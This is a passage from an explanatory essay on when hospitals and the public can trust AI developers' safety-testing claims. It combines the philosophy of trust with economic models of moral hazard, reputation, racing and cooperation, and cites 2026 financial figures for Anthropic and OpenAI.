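# Trusting AI developers and AI systems: incentives, reputation, shared goals and verification

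## What does it mean to trust an AI developer or an AI system?

To trust an AI developer, a company that trains and releases AI models, is to depend on it while leaving it some freedom in how it works and accepting the risk that it will do the work badly. Trust is a subject in moral philosophy and also in economics, which has long studied what happens when sellers know more than buyers. It comes up with AI because outsiders see very little of what a developer does. A customer can try a finished model but usually cannot see what went into its training or what the developer's staff found when they tested it. People who never use the model see even less, though it may still affect them.

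Suppose a hospital wants to connect an AI model to its patient records to summarise notes and draft letters. The company selling the model says it tested the model before release for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding a novice through making a pathogen. The hospital cannot repeat those tests. It has only a short document and a sales contact to go on, and its board wants an answer by the end of the month. Should the hospital rely on the company's statement?

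### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Whether the hospital trusts the company is unclear until we say what it trusts the company to do. Most philosophers treat trust as a relation with three parts: A trusts B to do X. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of trusting a neighbour to water a plant while you are away, but not to look after your daughter. Paul Faulkner argues that the two-part form, A trusts B, must come first, because infants trust their mothers without having any task in mind. That may be right about infants, but a hospital buying software always has tasks in mind. Here it would be trusting the company to test competently and to report the results truthfully, and a company could do one well and the other badly. Whether the model summarises clinical notes accurately is a separate question, and a buyer who "trusts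 the company" in general can easily confuse the three.

Reliance is weaker than trust. The philosopher Richard Holton defines relying on something happening as planning on the supposition that it will, which you can do even if you have doubts. People rely on chairs and alarm clocks. In Annette Baier's example, Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time, and if he had slept in one day they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Her paper *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which did much to end the "strange silence" she complained of about trust in moral philosophy, distinguishes trust from reliance by the reaction that fits a failure. Disappointment can fit a failure of mere reliance, but a sense of betrayal can make sense only if there was trust.

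Katherine Hawley, whose work on trust much of the later debate draws on, gives an everyday example. A colleague who misjudges quantities always brings too much lunch, and you eat the leftovers. You rely on the colleague, but you would have no complaint if there were no leftovers one day. If you had planned to eat together, you would expect an apology.

Trust also leaves the other party some discretion, within limits. Baier's babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind her intentions, because nobody left the decorating to her. For the economist Partha Dasgupta, trust applies before one can monitor what other people do, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* adds that, past some threshold, the more you monitor and constrain people, the less you trust them. The hospital would be leaving the company a great deal of discretion,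 because the company chose which abilities to test for, how hard to push the model, and what result counted as safe.

Trustworthiness is a property of the trusted party, not an attitude towards it. A trustworthy company is competent and willing to do what others trust it to do. People may trust a company that lacks this property or fail to trust one that has it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychological research, distinguishes between actual trustworthiness, perceived trustworthiness, the attitude of trust and trusting behaviour. In one cross-cultural study that the review cites, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. So a hospital can't learn much from people's heavy use of a model, or their warm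 feelings about it, about whether the developer tested it properly.

### Four accounts of what trust adds

Most philosophers think trust is reliance plus some extra factor. They disagree about what that factor is, which affects what the hospital should ask about the company.

Some views treat trust as simply an expectation about what someone will do. Diego Gambetta, whom *Theoretical Foundations of Trust* quotes, defined it as a level of A's subjective probability that B will perform some action, judged before A can monitor that action. Trusting is then a kind of bet. Suppose that by relying on the company's statement, the hospital gains G if the statement is true and loses L if it is false, and that the hospital gives the statement a probability p of being true. Relying on it is worthwhile, on average, when pG is larger than (1 − p)L, or equivalently when p is larger than L/(G + L). If L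 is nine times G, the hospital must be more than 90% confident. If L is ninety-nine times G, it must be more than 99% confident.

This way of thinking is useful, and Nickel and Vaesen (2012), in *Risk and Trust*, credit it with explaining why trust gets harder to justify as the stakes rise. Karen Jones has pressed the main objection, that it doesn't try to distinguish trust from mere reliance. The same calculation works for an alarm clock, or for people who do what is expected of them out of ill will. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, similarly object that a bare number is opaque, and argue that trust is a structure of beliefs about the other party's mind. A hospital that is 80% confident might doubt the company's skill or its honesty, and would need to respond very differently to each.

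The company's motive matters to the hospital even if the tests took place and the results were good, because past performance covers only past circumstances. To guess how the company will behave when a competitor is about to release first, or when a test result is awkward, the hospital needs some idea of why the company has behaved well so far.

Russell Hardin found the motive in self-interest. On his account of "encapsulated interest", A trusts B because B wants their relationship to continue and therefore has its own reasons to take A's interests seriously. He wrote in his 2002 book, as quoted by InterPARES Trust, that "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests." This account fits commerce well, since an AI company wants the hospital to renew its contract.

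The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample to Hardin's definition of trustworthiness. A sexist employer treats the women who work for him reasonably well because he wants to keep them around and enjoys daydreaming about having sex with them. He is trustworthy by Hardin's definition, because he values the relationship and serves most of their interests. But he ignores one interest that would matter very much to the women if they knew about it, and they would say he is not trustworthy. The case applies almost unchanged to the hospital because it depends on concealment. A seller who wants to keep a customer has reason to serve the interests that the customer can see the seller neglecting, but the customer can't see whether the seller has neglected to test thoroughly for dangerous abilities.

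For Baier, to trust people is to depend on their good will towards us, rather than on their habits, fear or greed. She allows that we can depend on more than one motive at once. We may rely on a shopkeeper's concern for profit to make him guard against poisoned food, and also trust him to want his customers unharmed, at least as long as that want does not get in the way of his profits. That last condition is important when we are trusting a company under pressure to release a product.

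Holton objected that relying on someone's good will is not enough for trust, since a confidence trickster relies on your kindness to get your money but does not trust you. Cogley's *Trust and the Trickster Problem* revises the good will account to meet this objection by connecting trust to relationships that carry obligations. On the revised account, to trust someone is to believe that they owe you good will, and the trickster does not believe his victim owes him any. The revision seems to work, but it makes trust depend on what the trusted party owes rather than what it feels. Others doubt that good will is even necessary, since people trust strangers without presuming it.

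Hawley argued that trusting someone to do X means believing that they have a commitment to do X and relying on them to meet it. It does not require them to have any particular motive. The commitment can be explicit or implicit, and they need not have made it to you. For example, if your daughter's friend promises her a lift home from a party, you can trust the friend to keep the promise.

Andrew Kirton offers a counterexample to this. A navy veteran's ship had sunk, and he and the other enlisted men were struggling in the water while the officers sat fairly safely on lifeboats. He trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first. They saved the officers first anyway, and he felt betrayed. If his trust makes sense, people sometimes trust others to break their commitments. A similar problem could arise in AI testing. A company could run every test on its published list, notice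 a worrying ability that was not on the list, and release the model anyway. It would have kept its commitment, but the hospital would still feel betrayed when it found out.

No account of trust is generally accepted. Hawley's is probably the most practical for judging a company, since the hospital can read a published commitment but not the company's motives. But it doesn't cover whether the company will keep its commitments, which is what the hospital most wants to know. To estimate that, the hospital has to go back to motives and probabilities.

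### A company's word

All these accounts were developed to explain trust between individual people, not trust in companies. In *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* (2017), Hawley doubts that the distinction between trust and reliance is worth keeping for organisations. Someone who tells you something takes responsibility for its truth, but a spokesperson does not, because her duty is to speak for the group. Perhaps nobody in the group knows whether the statement is true. Hawley compares such a statement to a reading from a complex machine. If the reading is wrong, we can blame the people who designed, operated or maintained the machine without supposing that the machine lied. She concludes that we would lose little by talking about how reliable groups are instead, though she does not claim to have proved that groups cannot be trustworthy.

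Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, thinks we would lose something. His example is a factory that may be polluting a town's water. A resident can take the company at its word, read the evidence it files with the regulator, or test the waste water, perhaps with other residents who share the cost of an expert. Relying on the company's word carries a risk that testing the water does not, because somebody chose the words and may have chosen them to mislead. Bennett also points out that most readers of a long scientific report have neither the time nor the training to check its sources, so if they cannot take the organisation's word, they have very little to go on. He concedes to Hawley that if a corporation cannot feel the pain it caused, anger at it, such as the anger at BP after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, may be legitimate but still be more like anger at a broken machine than resentment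 of a person.

For the hospital the difference is smaller than it looks. Following Hawley, it would examine the process behind the statement: who ran the tests, who could overrule them, who edited the summary. Following Bennett, it would do the same and remember that the summary may be an attempt to sell it something. (Whether anyone can trust the AI model itself, or can only rely on it, is a separate dispute.)

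### Hidden information and moral hazard

The hospital has to consider trust because of two problems familiar to economists. One is hidden information, where the seller knows things about the product that the buyer does not. The economist George Akerlof showed how this can spoil a whole market, which he called a "market for lemons", after the slang for a bad used car.

Suppose hospitals would pay 100 for a carefully tested AI model and 40 for a carelessly tested one, but can't tell which is which. If half the models on sale are of each kind, a sensible hospital will pay at most 70, the average of the two values. If careful testing raises a developer's costs to 80, a careful developer loses money on every sale, so it either stops testing carefully or leaves the market. Once hospitals realize that only carelessly tested models remain, they will pay only 40. Hospitals and careful developers would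 both have preferred to trade carefully tested models at 90, but none are left on the market.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that this is happening in AI, where good and bad systems are marketed in the same language and buyers discount all the claims equally. Investors also seem unable to tell the systems apart. In a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners reported in the paper, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but 27% felt they had internal expertise on the subject and only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey was small and self-reported. Still, venture capitalists can question a company closely before investing, and a hospital's purchasing office is unlikely to be better at telling good systems from bad ones.

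Moral hazard, unlike hidden information, concerns what the company does. It is the temptation to take less care when others cannot see how much care is taken, or when others will bear the loss. Both conditions hold for the hospital's supplier. One developer might give its testers two months and a large budget to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model, while another gives them a weekend. Both could then say truthfully, in the same words, that they tested the model before release. The quality of testing can therefore fall without anyone lying, because a weekend of testing is cheaper and looks the same from outside.

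A buyer can try to assess either the danger itself or the company. Nickel and Vaesen give the example of a firm hired to dredge a harbour where the mud may contain contaminants. The client could study the contaminants and work out the risk. Or it could rely on the firm to know its business, because the firm wants to keep its good name and regulators are watching. The more the client investigates and controls, the less it needs to trust. *Trust or Check?* (2026) even defines trust in its model as reduced monitoring.

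How much evidence people need before trusting an AI developer or system depends on what they could lose if they are wrong. Nickel and Vaesen borrow an example from the theory of knowledge, in which two neighbours both remember that the bank was open on a recent Saturday. One has an errand that could wait a week, while the other will lose his home if he does not deposit his pay before Monday. Many philosophers think the memory is good enough for the first neighbour but not the second, though the intuition is contested. Similarly, a person who uses an AI model to write birthday verses and a hospital that connects the same model to its patient records can read the same statement from the company, but the hospital should ask for more evidence.

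### What the hospital would look for

*The Value of Trust* argues that trust should normally follow the evidence. There are exceptions, as when parents sometimes lend a teenager the car without much evidence of good sense, hoping that the trust will encourage it. A hospital should not trust a software supplier this way when patients' records are at stake. It needs evidence, which can come from the supplier's incentives, its reputation, the goals it shares with the hospital, or verification by outsiders.

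To assess the company's incentives, the hospital would ask what the company would lose if its statement were false. It might look for a contract that makes the company pay if the testing did not take place as described. It would want to know whether the company was rushing to meet a release date, and how much the hospital's business is worth to it. Above all, it would ask how anyone would discover a false statement, because even a large penalty does little if discovery is very unlikely.

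Reputation means what others believe about the company from its past conduct, and the business it gains or loses as a result. Dasgupta's *Trust as a Commodity* treats reputation as a capital asset that people invest in because it gets others to trust them. The hospital would compare the company's earlier safety claims with what later came out, preferably from sources other than the company. It would also have to ask whether poor testing usually comes to light. If it does not, a clean record could mean either that the testing was good or that nobody noticed it was poor.

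A company might also have its own reasons, as the hospital does, for wanting dangerous models kept off the market. Such shared goals are the closest a company comes to Baier's good will. A mission statement is weak evidence of these goals, because a company without them could publish the same statement for free. The hospital would instead look for a costly signal, an act too expensive for a company that did not mean it, such as holding back a model and losing sales as a result. Baier's remark about the shopkeeper gives the right test, which is what the company did when safety and profit conflicted.

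Verification means checking the claim against evidence that does not depend on the company's word. Bennett's factory shows the steps. The hospital could ask for the full test report, including the methods, the results and the exact version of the model, since the version on sale may not be the one the company tested. The full report would be better evidence than a press release, but the company would still have written it. A report from an outside expert with access to the model would be better still, though the hospital would want to know who paid the expert and whether the company could block publication. Incentives, reputation and shared goals are all reasons to believe the company, and good verification reduces the hospital's need to rely on them.

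Liability, regulation and insurance are control mechanisms, which limit a developer's choices or change what it gains from them. They help the hospital by strengthening the grounds for trust it already has, rather than by adding a new one. A law that makes a developer pay for harm changes its incentives, and a rule that opens its records to an auditor makes verification possible. Baier also gives a small example of control: after somebody has poisoned food on a shop's shelves, customers may rely on their fellow shoppers' fear of the new security guards. She would not call that trust, but Thomas Hobbes would have. He thought people could seldom cooperate safely without a powerful authority to enforce their promises, and he understood trust as the confidence that such an authority makes reasonable. The hospital doesn't need to settle which definition is right, but it should check that the controls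 are enforced, because a law that no one enforces does not change what the developer stands to lose.

### The bystander

Suppose somebody uses the company's model to break into the computers that run the water supply in a town far from the hospital. A woman there who has never heard of the company depended on its testing as much as the hospital did, and arguably more, but it would be odd to say that she trusted the company. Nickel and Vaesen hold that dependence which comes only from a lack of alternatives is not trust, and she never had an alternative or even a decision to make.

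She cannot do most of what the hospital can, such as ask for the test report or write a penalty into a contract. She has no business to take elsewhere, so the company's reputation matters to her only if other people punish it on her behalf. Hardin's account gives her no grounds for trust, because she has no relationship with the company that it would want to continue. Hawley's account gives her slightly more, because people can rely on a commitment that was not made to them. If the company has publicly promised to test its models, that promise can cover her too, though she has no way to enforce it. The hospital's patients are in a position somewhere between hers and the hospital's. They may have chosen the hospital, but they did not choose the software, and they depend on the hospital having asked the right questions.

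The hospital may not ask these questions. It has good reason to care whether the model could break into the hospital's network, but much less reason to care whether it could help a stranger make a pathogen, because that danger comes from the company's other users and exists whether or not the hospital signs. Yet detecting that kind of danger is a large part of the purpose of testing for dangerous abilities. The harm would fall mainly on people who are neither customers nor investors of the company, while the customers are the ones in a position to demand proof. Careful buyers could therefore protect themselves quite well and leave these other people as exposed as before. Someone the company cannot ignore, such as a regulator, a court or an insurer, would have to ask questions on their behalf.

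## When do a developer's own incentives make it safe to rely on it?

The hospital can often estimate what a company stands to gain and lose without knowing anything about the character of the people who run it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that Hardin's account may explain trust between people who can predict little about each other beyond where their self-interest lies. A hospital and its software supplier are usually in that position. To study how much the supplier has to want the relationship to continue, economists use a repeated game, a model in which the same parties deal with each other repeatedly and each can respond to what the other did before.

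### The repeated game

Suppose the developer makes a profit of V from the hospital every year. One year it can gain g by skipping a safeguard, such as a round of testing it had promised. With probability p the hospital finds out and never buys from it again. Otherwise business goes on as before.

A profit next year is worth less to the developer than the same profit now. So we multiply next year's profit by a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, the following year's by δ², and so on. The future business that the developer puts at risk is then worth

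δV + δ²V + δ³V + … = δV/(1 − δ).

Since the hospital finds out only with probability p, the expected loss is p times that amount. The developer has no reason to skip the safeguard as long as

g ≤ pδV/(1 − δ).

Suppose V is 10 and p is 0.1. If δ is 0.9, the future business is worth 90, and a one-in-ten chance of losing it costs the developer 9 on average. The developer will therefore keep any safeguard if skipping it would gain at most 9. If δ is 0.5, the future business is worth only 10 and the limit falls to 1. Only the more patient developer would keep a safeguard that costs 5, even though the customer, the price and the chance of discovery are the same for both.

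The same limit on g applies to a developer that plans to skip the safeguard every year until the hospital finds out. Such a developer expects to earn (V + g)/(1 − δ(1 − p)) in total, which exceeds the honest total of V/(1 − δ) exactly when g is above that limit. So if skipping the safeguard once is more profitable than being honest, skipping it every year is too.

### What the terms mean for an AI company

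V is profit rather than revenue, but for a large AI company the two are fairly close. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on the computing needed to serve its customers, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. It spent far more on developing future models, but it would not save that money if a customer left. Losing a customer therefore costs the company most of what that customer was paying.

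A safeguard usually applies to a whole model rather than to one customer. If the developer skips a round of testing, it skips it for everyone who uses the model and keeps the whole saving. One hospital's V is tiny compared with that saving. The V that matters is the profit from all the customers who would leave over the same discovery. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. Each of those five therefore has some influence on its own. The hospital has influence only if other customers would leave too, which depends on the developer's reputation.

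The gain g includes the testers' pay and the computing they use, but much of it is time. More than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models no more than six months old, as Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, points out. If a model sells well for only about half a year, two months of extra testing is a long time to wait. (The developer doesn't lose two months of revenue, because it goes on selling the previous model. What it loses depends mostly on what its rivals release in the meantime.)

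The probability p that the customer finds out and leaves because of it varies enormously between safeguards. Doctors will notice if the developer skimps on checking that the model summarises clinical notes correctly, but the hospital may never learn that it skimped on testing whether the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. If p is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the patient developer's limit drops from 9 to 0.9.

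The discount factor δ reflects both interest and the chance that the relationship will end within a year for some unrelated reason. An interest rate of about 11% alone gives a δ of 0.9. Adding a 45% chance each year that the relationship ends lowers δ to about 0.5.

The condition has no term for harm to anyone else, so a safeguard that protects the woman in the distant town counts only to the extent that the developer would lose business by skipping it.

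### Is the future long enough?

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, describe how these incentives might fail. They expect companies to take safety seriously when they look far enough ahead and deal repeatedly with customers and regulators who want it. But they warn that if AI progress is very rapid, development may be more like a game played once. A company that got years ahead of everyone else might be able to undermine its competitors or seize resources, and the value of doing so would depend little on what customers thought of its products.

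If the patient developer expects the hospital's business to be important for only two more years, the future value it puts at risk is 9 + 8.1 = 17.1 rather than 90, and the limit on g drops from 9 to 1.71.

In 2019 this was a fairly speculative worry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the document the company filed with US regulators before selling shares to the public, reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI systems improve AI systems. He says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. People who believe that have some reason to treat the next few years as decisive and to give little weight to customers in the 2030s.

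There is evidence on the other side, some of it in the same filing. Kahn reports that Anthropic has committed to buying at least $475 billion of computing from cloud companies, and it is hard to see how it could pay without keeping customers for many years. Askell and colleagues also point out that companies might compete indefinitely to stay slightly ahead, with no final winner. In many industries, late entrants do better than pioneers because they can learn from the pioneers' research and mistakes.

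So the developer's horizon is probably longer than the most dramatic stories suggest. But a long horizon helps the hospital only if the developer's future earnings depend on how it treats customers now. A very patient company could still believe that whoever has the best model in 2029 will win that year's customers, regardless of how carefully it tested its models in 2026. Such a company would expect careless testing now to have little effect on its future earnings.

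### Can customers leave?

About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to how much they use, and many contracts let customers cut their usage or end the deal with little or no notice. Customers' freedom to leave helps discipline the company. But Kahn also describes Anthropic offering cheaper rates to customers who sign non-cancellable deals for several years with a minimum spend, which makes it harder for them to leave.

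A long contract weakens the customer's threat to leave, even though it looks like the lasting relationship Hardin had in mind. Suppose the hospital has signed for this year and three more. If it discovers a skipped safeguard now, the developer loses nothing until the contract runs out. The business at risk is then worth δ⁴V/(1 − δ), or about 66 for the patient developer, and the limit on g is 6.6 instead of 9. For the impatient developer, the limit drops from 1 to 0.125. A hospital tempted by the discount should ask for a clause that lets it out if the developer did not do the testing it described.

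Switching to another developer is also hard in practice, because the hospital will have trained its staff on the model and perhaps built other software around it. If the hospital suspects that every other developer tests just as carelessly, it has little reason to switch, and the developer can work that out too.

Still, businesses do switch developers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the growth to new models, lower prices and software agents that automate work, at a time when Anthropic's growth had slowed. Mowshowitz likewise thinks Anthropic suffered because people disliked several of its models and a rival's model was impressive. Customers can therefore punish a developer within months. In these accounts, they did so over worse models and higher prices, and neither account mentions anyone leaving over safety testing.

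### Safety or speed

So far the model has treated keeping the safeguard as safe for the developer's business. In a race it may not be. Suppose careful testing delays a release, and with probability q the customer leaves for a faster rival while it waits. Write F for the value of the future business, δV/(1 − δ). A careful developer now expects to keep (1 − q)F, and a careless one g + (1 − p)F, so the condition becomes

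g ≤ (p − q)F.

For the patient developer, F is 90. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.05, the limit on g is 4.5, half of what it was. If q is also 0.1, the limit is zero. If q is larger than p, the developer does better by skipping the safeguard even if testing takes time but no money. Patience makes this worse, because a developer that values the customer's future business more has a stronger reason to keep it by moving quickly.

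Nobody has published good estimates of p and q for AI testing. But q could easily be larger than p for the more obscure safeguards, because the hospital can see a new model's abilities and price on the day of release, while the quality of the testing may never become known.

Several developers reasoning this way can produce what Askell and colleagues call a race to the bottom on safety. One company cuts its testing to move faster. Its rivals fall behind, so they cut theirs too. Each company may end up roughly where it was in the race, but all of them are releasing riskier systems. Askell and colleagues ask why this doesn't happen in every industry where speed is valuable, such as pharmaceuticals. The answer they find most plausible is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products, which limits how careless they can be.

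### The money in 2026

Developers appear to be racing very hard, judging by the sums involved. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, yet the company "remains far off from profitability", according to the Wall Street Journal (quoted in Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) puts the operating loss for the quarter at $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the quarter before. The company therefore spent roughly $21 billion to bring in $10 billion. It was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off any public listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times.

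Anthropic's accounts are much better than they first appear. Nolan reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for the increased value of notes that convert into the company's shares. The operating loss was $693 million, and the business generated $3.9 billion in cash. The company raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX had set the previous record of $75 billion in June.

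Anthropic's commitments will strain its finances. The $475 billion it has committed to computing is about seven years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, and chip leases could bring the total to $750 billion. It owes much of this even if its customers use little of the computing. The company told investors, in a passage Kahn quotes, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

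A company that needs money soon gives more weight to this year's gains, which means a lower δ in the model. OpenAI's advertising may be an example. Landymore recalls that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called adverts in its chatbot "unsettling" and a "last resort". The company began showing them in February 2026, and by August it said they were on course to bring in $1 billion a year. Altman's remarks were not a safety commitment, and "last resort" allowed for adverts later, but the change shows the kind of promise a company drops when it is losing more than $10 billion a quarter.

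The effect of a public listing is less clear. Shareholders who watch quarterly results may push a company towards speed; Mowshowitz, for example, calls Anthropic's revenue growth of 45% in three months "not good". But the investors who briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion were paying mostly for future profits, so they have reason to dislike anything that might destroy those profits. Anthropic had $131 billion in cash even before the listing, by Mowshowitz's count, so it can certainly afford the testers, but giving them enough time is harder.

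### Do only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier?

Some people draw a stronger conclusion from figures like these. *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (2024), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that only companies that maximise profit can keep developing the most capable models. Such models need enormous amounts of computing, which only investors and cloud companies can supply, and these backers have to justify the spending. If a developer gives up much profit for the sake of safety, they can take their money and chips to a competitor that doesn't, and the competitor will take its place. The argument applies even if the developer's founders are honest and care deeply about safety.

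The Financial Times column *AI companies are just companies* argues that across the industry, when profit conflicts with a company's stated principles, "profit will win every time." Events at OpenAI in November 2023 are consistent with this view. The board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, offered jobs to him and any staff who wanted to follow, and he returned to OpenAI within days.

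This argument, which implies that the hospital should ignore the company's motives and just estimate g, p, δ and V, seems too strong. Markets don't eliminate every company that passes up some profit, especially when there are only a few companies and each has hundreds of billions of dollars behind it. Investors can also knowingly accept limits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) disclosed that the law requires the company to balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and its stated public purpose, and that a body organised by the founders would hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. Investors still bought a record amount of shares. These limits weaken investors' control, but they don't change the cloud companies' contracts, and a founder with a majority of the votes still has to pay for computing.

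Another reply is that developers do maximise profit, but that this isn't bad for safety because business customers pay for reliability. A bank or a hospital does not want a model that invents facts, ignores instructions or leaks records, so a developer that wants their money has to make its models dependable. This argument has some merit. Businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue, and Landymore reports that OpenAI's president says the same is now true there. Much of the research that makes models follow instructions better also makes them safer. Even the Financial Times column grants that the profit motive is usually compatible with the common good.

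If customers' demand for reliability drove safety work, though, companies would probably study how their models fail in places like hospitals. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked at 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five large AI companies and six universities. Only 4% of the corporate papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as medical and financial uses, persuasion, misinformation or invented facts. Strauss and colleagues argue that the companies best placed to see such problems also have economic reasons to play them down. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the universities' figure was only 6%, which commercial incentives can hardly explain, and because companies may do a lot of reliability work that they never publish.

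The bigger problem is that customers pay for the reliability they want, and some want less of it than the public does. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies, according to Nolan. If that share held in the first half of the year, it comes to around $1 billion. The company found these customers and disclosed the figure, but stricter enforcement would have cost it money, because every one of them was paying for something the safeguards were meant to prevent.

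Askell and colleagues also treat companies as pure profit-seekers for much of their analysis, but only as a kind of worst case. They find the assumption implausible because these companies are run and staffed by people who care about the effects of their work. They add that the assumption can be self-fulfilling. If customers and rivals expect a developer to cut corners whenever that is profitable, the developer gets little credit for not doing so.

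### When rivals have reason to cooperate

Each developer's incentives depend partly on what its rivals do, so developers might do better by agreeing to be careful. OpenAI, summarising the 2019 paper, observed that companies may prefer to compete with safe systems but believe they can't, because others might beat them to market. Askell and colleagues analyse this as a game between two developers, each of which can either cooperate, by keeping up an acceptable level of safety work, or defect. Developers that cooperate in this sense can still compete fiercely on everything else.

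A developer gets a if both are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if it alone is careless, and d if both are careless. Let t be its confidence that its rival will be careful. It has reason to be careful itself when

ta + (1 − t)b > tc + (1 − t)d.

Suppose two competing developers each get 6 if both are careful and 2 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and its careless rival gets 8. Each does better by being careless whatever the other does, so both are careless and get 2, when they could have had 6. Now suppose customers would pay less for a product they knew to be unsafe, so that a careless developer with a careful rival gets 5 instead of 8. A developer then has reason to be careful if it is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will be careful. If a careful developer that fell behind could also keep some of its business, and so got 1 instead of 0, that threshold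 would fall to 50%.

The paper names five things that help developers cooperate, and these numbers illustrate three of them: more trust between the developers, less to gain from taking advantage of the other, and less to lose if the other takes advantage of you. The other two are a larger benefit when everyone is careful and a worse outcome when nobody is. Cooperation is harder when the leaders are close together, because saving a little time may decide who is in front. OpenAI and Anthropic were very close in late 2026.

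Repeated dealings should help here, as they do with customers, because a developer that breaks an agreement this year can expect its rivals to abandon the agreement next year if they notice the breach. The paper acknowledges that it may be unclear in practice whether a company is keeping to an agreement, and that companies may also fall short unintentionally.

Anthropic's position in 2026 fits the model quite well. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company will bring outside evaluators into its offices on its own initiative, but will accept the other parts of a plan for "pacing the frontier" only if the whole industry does. A company would take this position if it sincerely wanted to slow down but didn't trust its rivals to do the same, or if it had no intention of slowing down and expected them to refuse. Outsiders could tell which was true only if the rivals agreed and Anthropic then had to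 act.

Other industries have tried this kind of cooperation, with mixed results. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes and report that people generally consider the nuclear power industry's inspection body more successful than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. They suggest this may be because the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the scheme and impose real penalties. If AI developers only promised one another to test for two months, they would have no such regulator, and any of them could quietly go back to testing for a weekend.

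## How far does reputation discipline AI companies?

The hospital's threat to take its business elsewhere matters to the company only if other customers hear what happened and leave too. A company with a reputation to lose has to weigh what it saves by skipping a safeguard against its sales to the whole market. Economists have worked out when the risk of losing those sales is enough to keep a company honest, and they have measured what companies in other industries lost when their misconduct became known.

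### What a good name is worth

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, showed that the threat of losing all future sales won't stop companies from cheating unless the price is high enough. They modelled a market with no courts to enforce promises and no managers who value honesty for its own sake. Buyers in this market can't judge quality before they buy, but they discover it afterwards and tell everyone else, and nobody buys from a known cheat again.

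In the earlier example, hospitals would pay 100 for a carefully tested model that costs the developer 80. Suppose a carelessly tested one costs 30. If competition pushes the price of careful models down to 80, an honest developer makes no profit. A dishonest one saves 50 by testing carelessly and then loses all its customers, but serving them honestly at that price would have earned it nothing. Hospitals can work this out, so they will not pay 80 for a promise of careful testing.

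At a price of 90, an honest developer makes 10 from each hospital every year. With a discount factor of 0.9, that future business is worth 90, more than the 50 it could save by cheating. The extra 10 is a price premium, which a developer loses if it cheats. In this example, any price above about 86 is enough. A cheat might also sell far more than usual before customers find out. Klein and Leffler show that a high enough premium still deters cheating unless the cheat can expand its sales very greatly. At an interest rate of 5%, it would have to expand them by more than 20 times. They credit a version of the idea to Adam Smith, who observed in 1776 that goldsmiths earned more than other workmen of equal skill because customers had to trust them with precious metals.

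Klein and Leffler argue that the premium survives competition because companies compete by spending on things that are useless to anyone else, such as advertising a brand, until little overall profit is left. A company can't recover that money, so if it cheats, it loses all the future income the spending was meant to earn. The cost of training an AI model is much like this spending, because a developer can't get it back if its customers leave. Serving those customers costs little compared with what they pay, so an AI company can lose money overall and still have a great deal of business to protect.

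So the big developers probably have enough at stake, but the other conditions are harder to meet. Somebody has to discover the bad conduct, the news has to reach other buyers, and those buyers have to care enough to leave. Klein and Leffler assume that all of this happens. If hospitals discover a skipped test only some of the time, a developer charging 90 stays honest only when the chance of discovery is above 56%. If the chance is 10%, the price would have to be about 136 to keep the developer honest, and hospitals will pay at most 100.

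Buyers also need to know which company made a bad product. Klein and Leffler point out that when buyers can't tell, the company loses only some of the future sales that its poor quality drives away, and the rest of its industry loses the others. For example, a hospital that buys note-taking software may not know which developer's model the software uses.

### What misconduct cost other companies

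Losing its reputation can be a severe punishment for a company. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied 585 companies that US authorities pursued for misrepresenting their finances between 1978 and 2002. On average, these companies lost 38% of their market value as the news came out. Part of the drop came from investors correcting valuations they had based on false figures, and part came from the fines and lawsuits they expected. Karpoff and colleagues estimated both effects, subtracted them, and attributed the rest to lost reputation.

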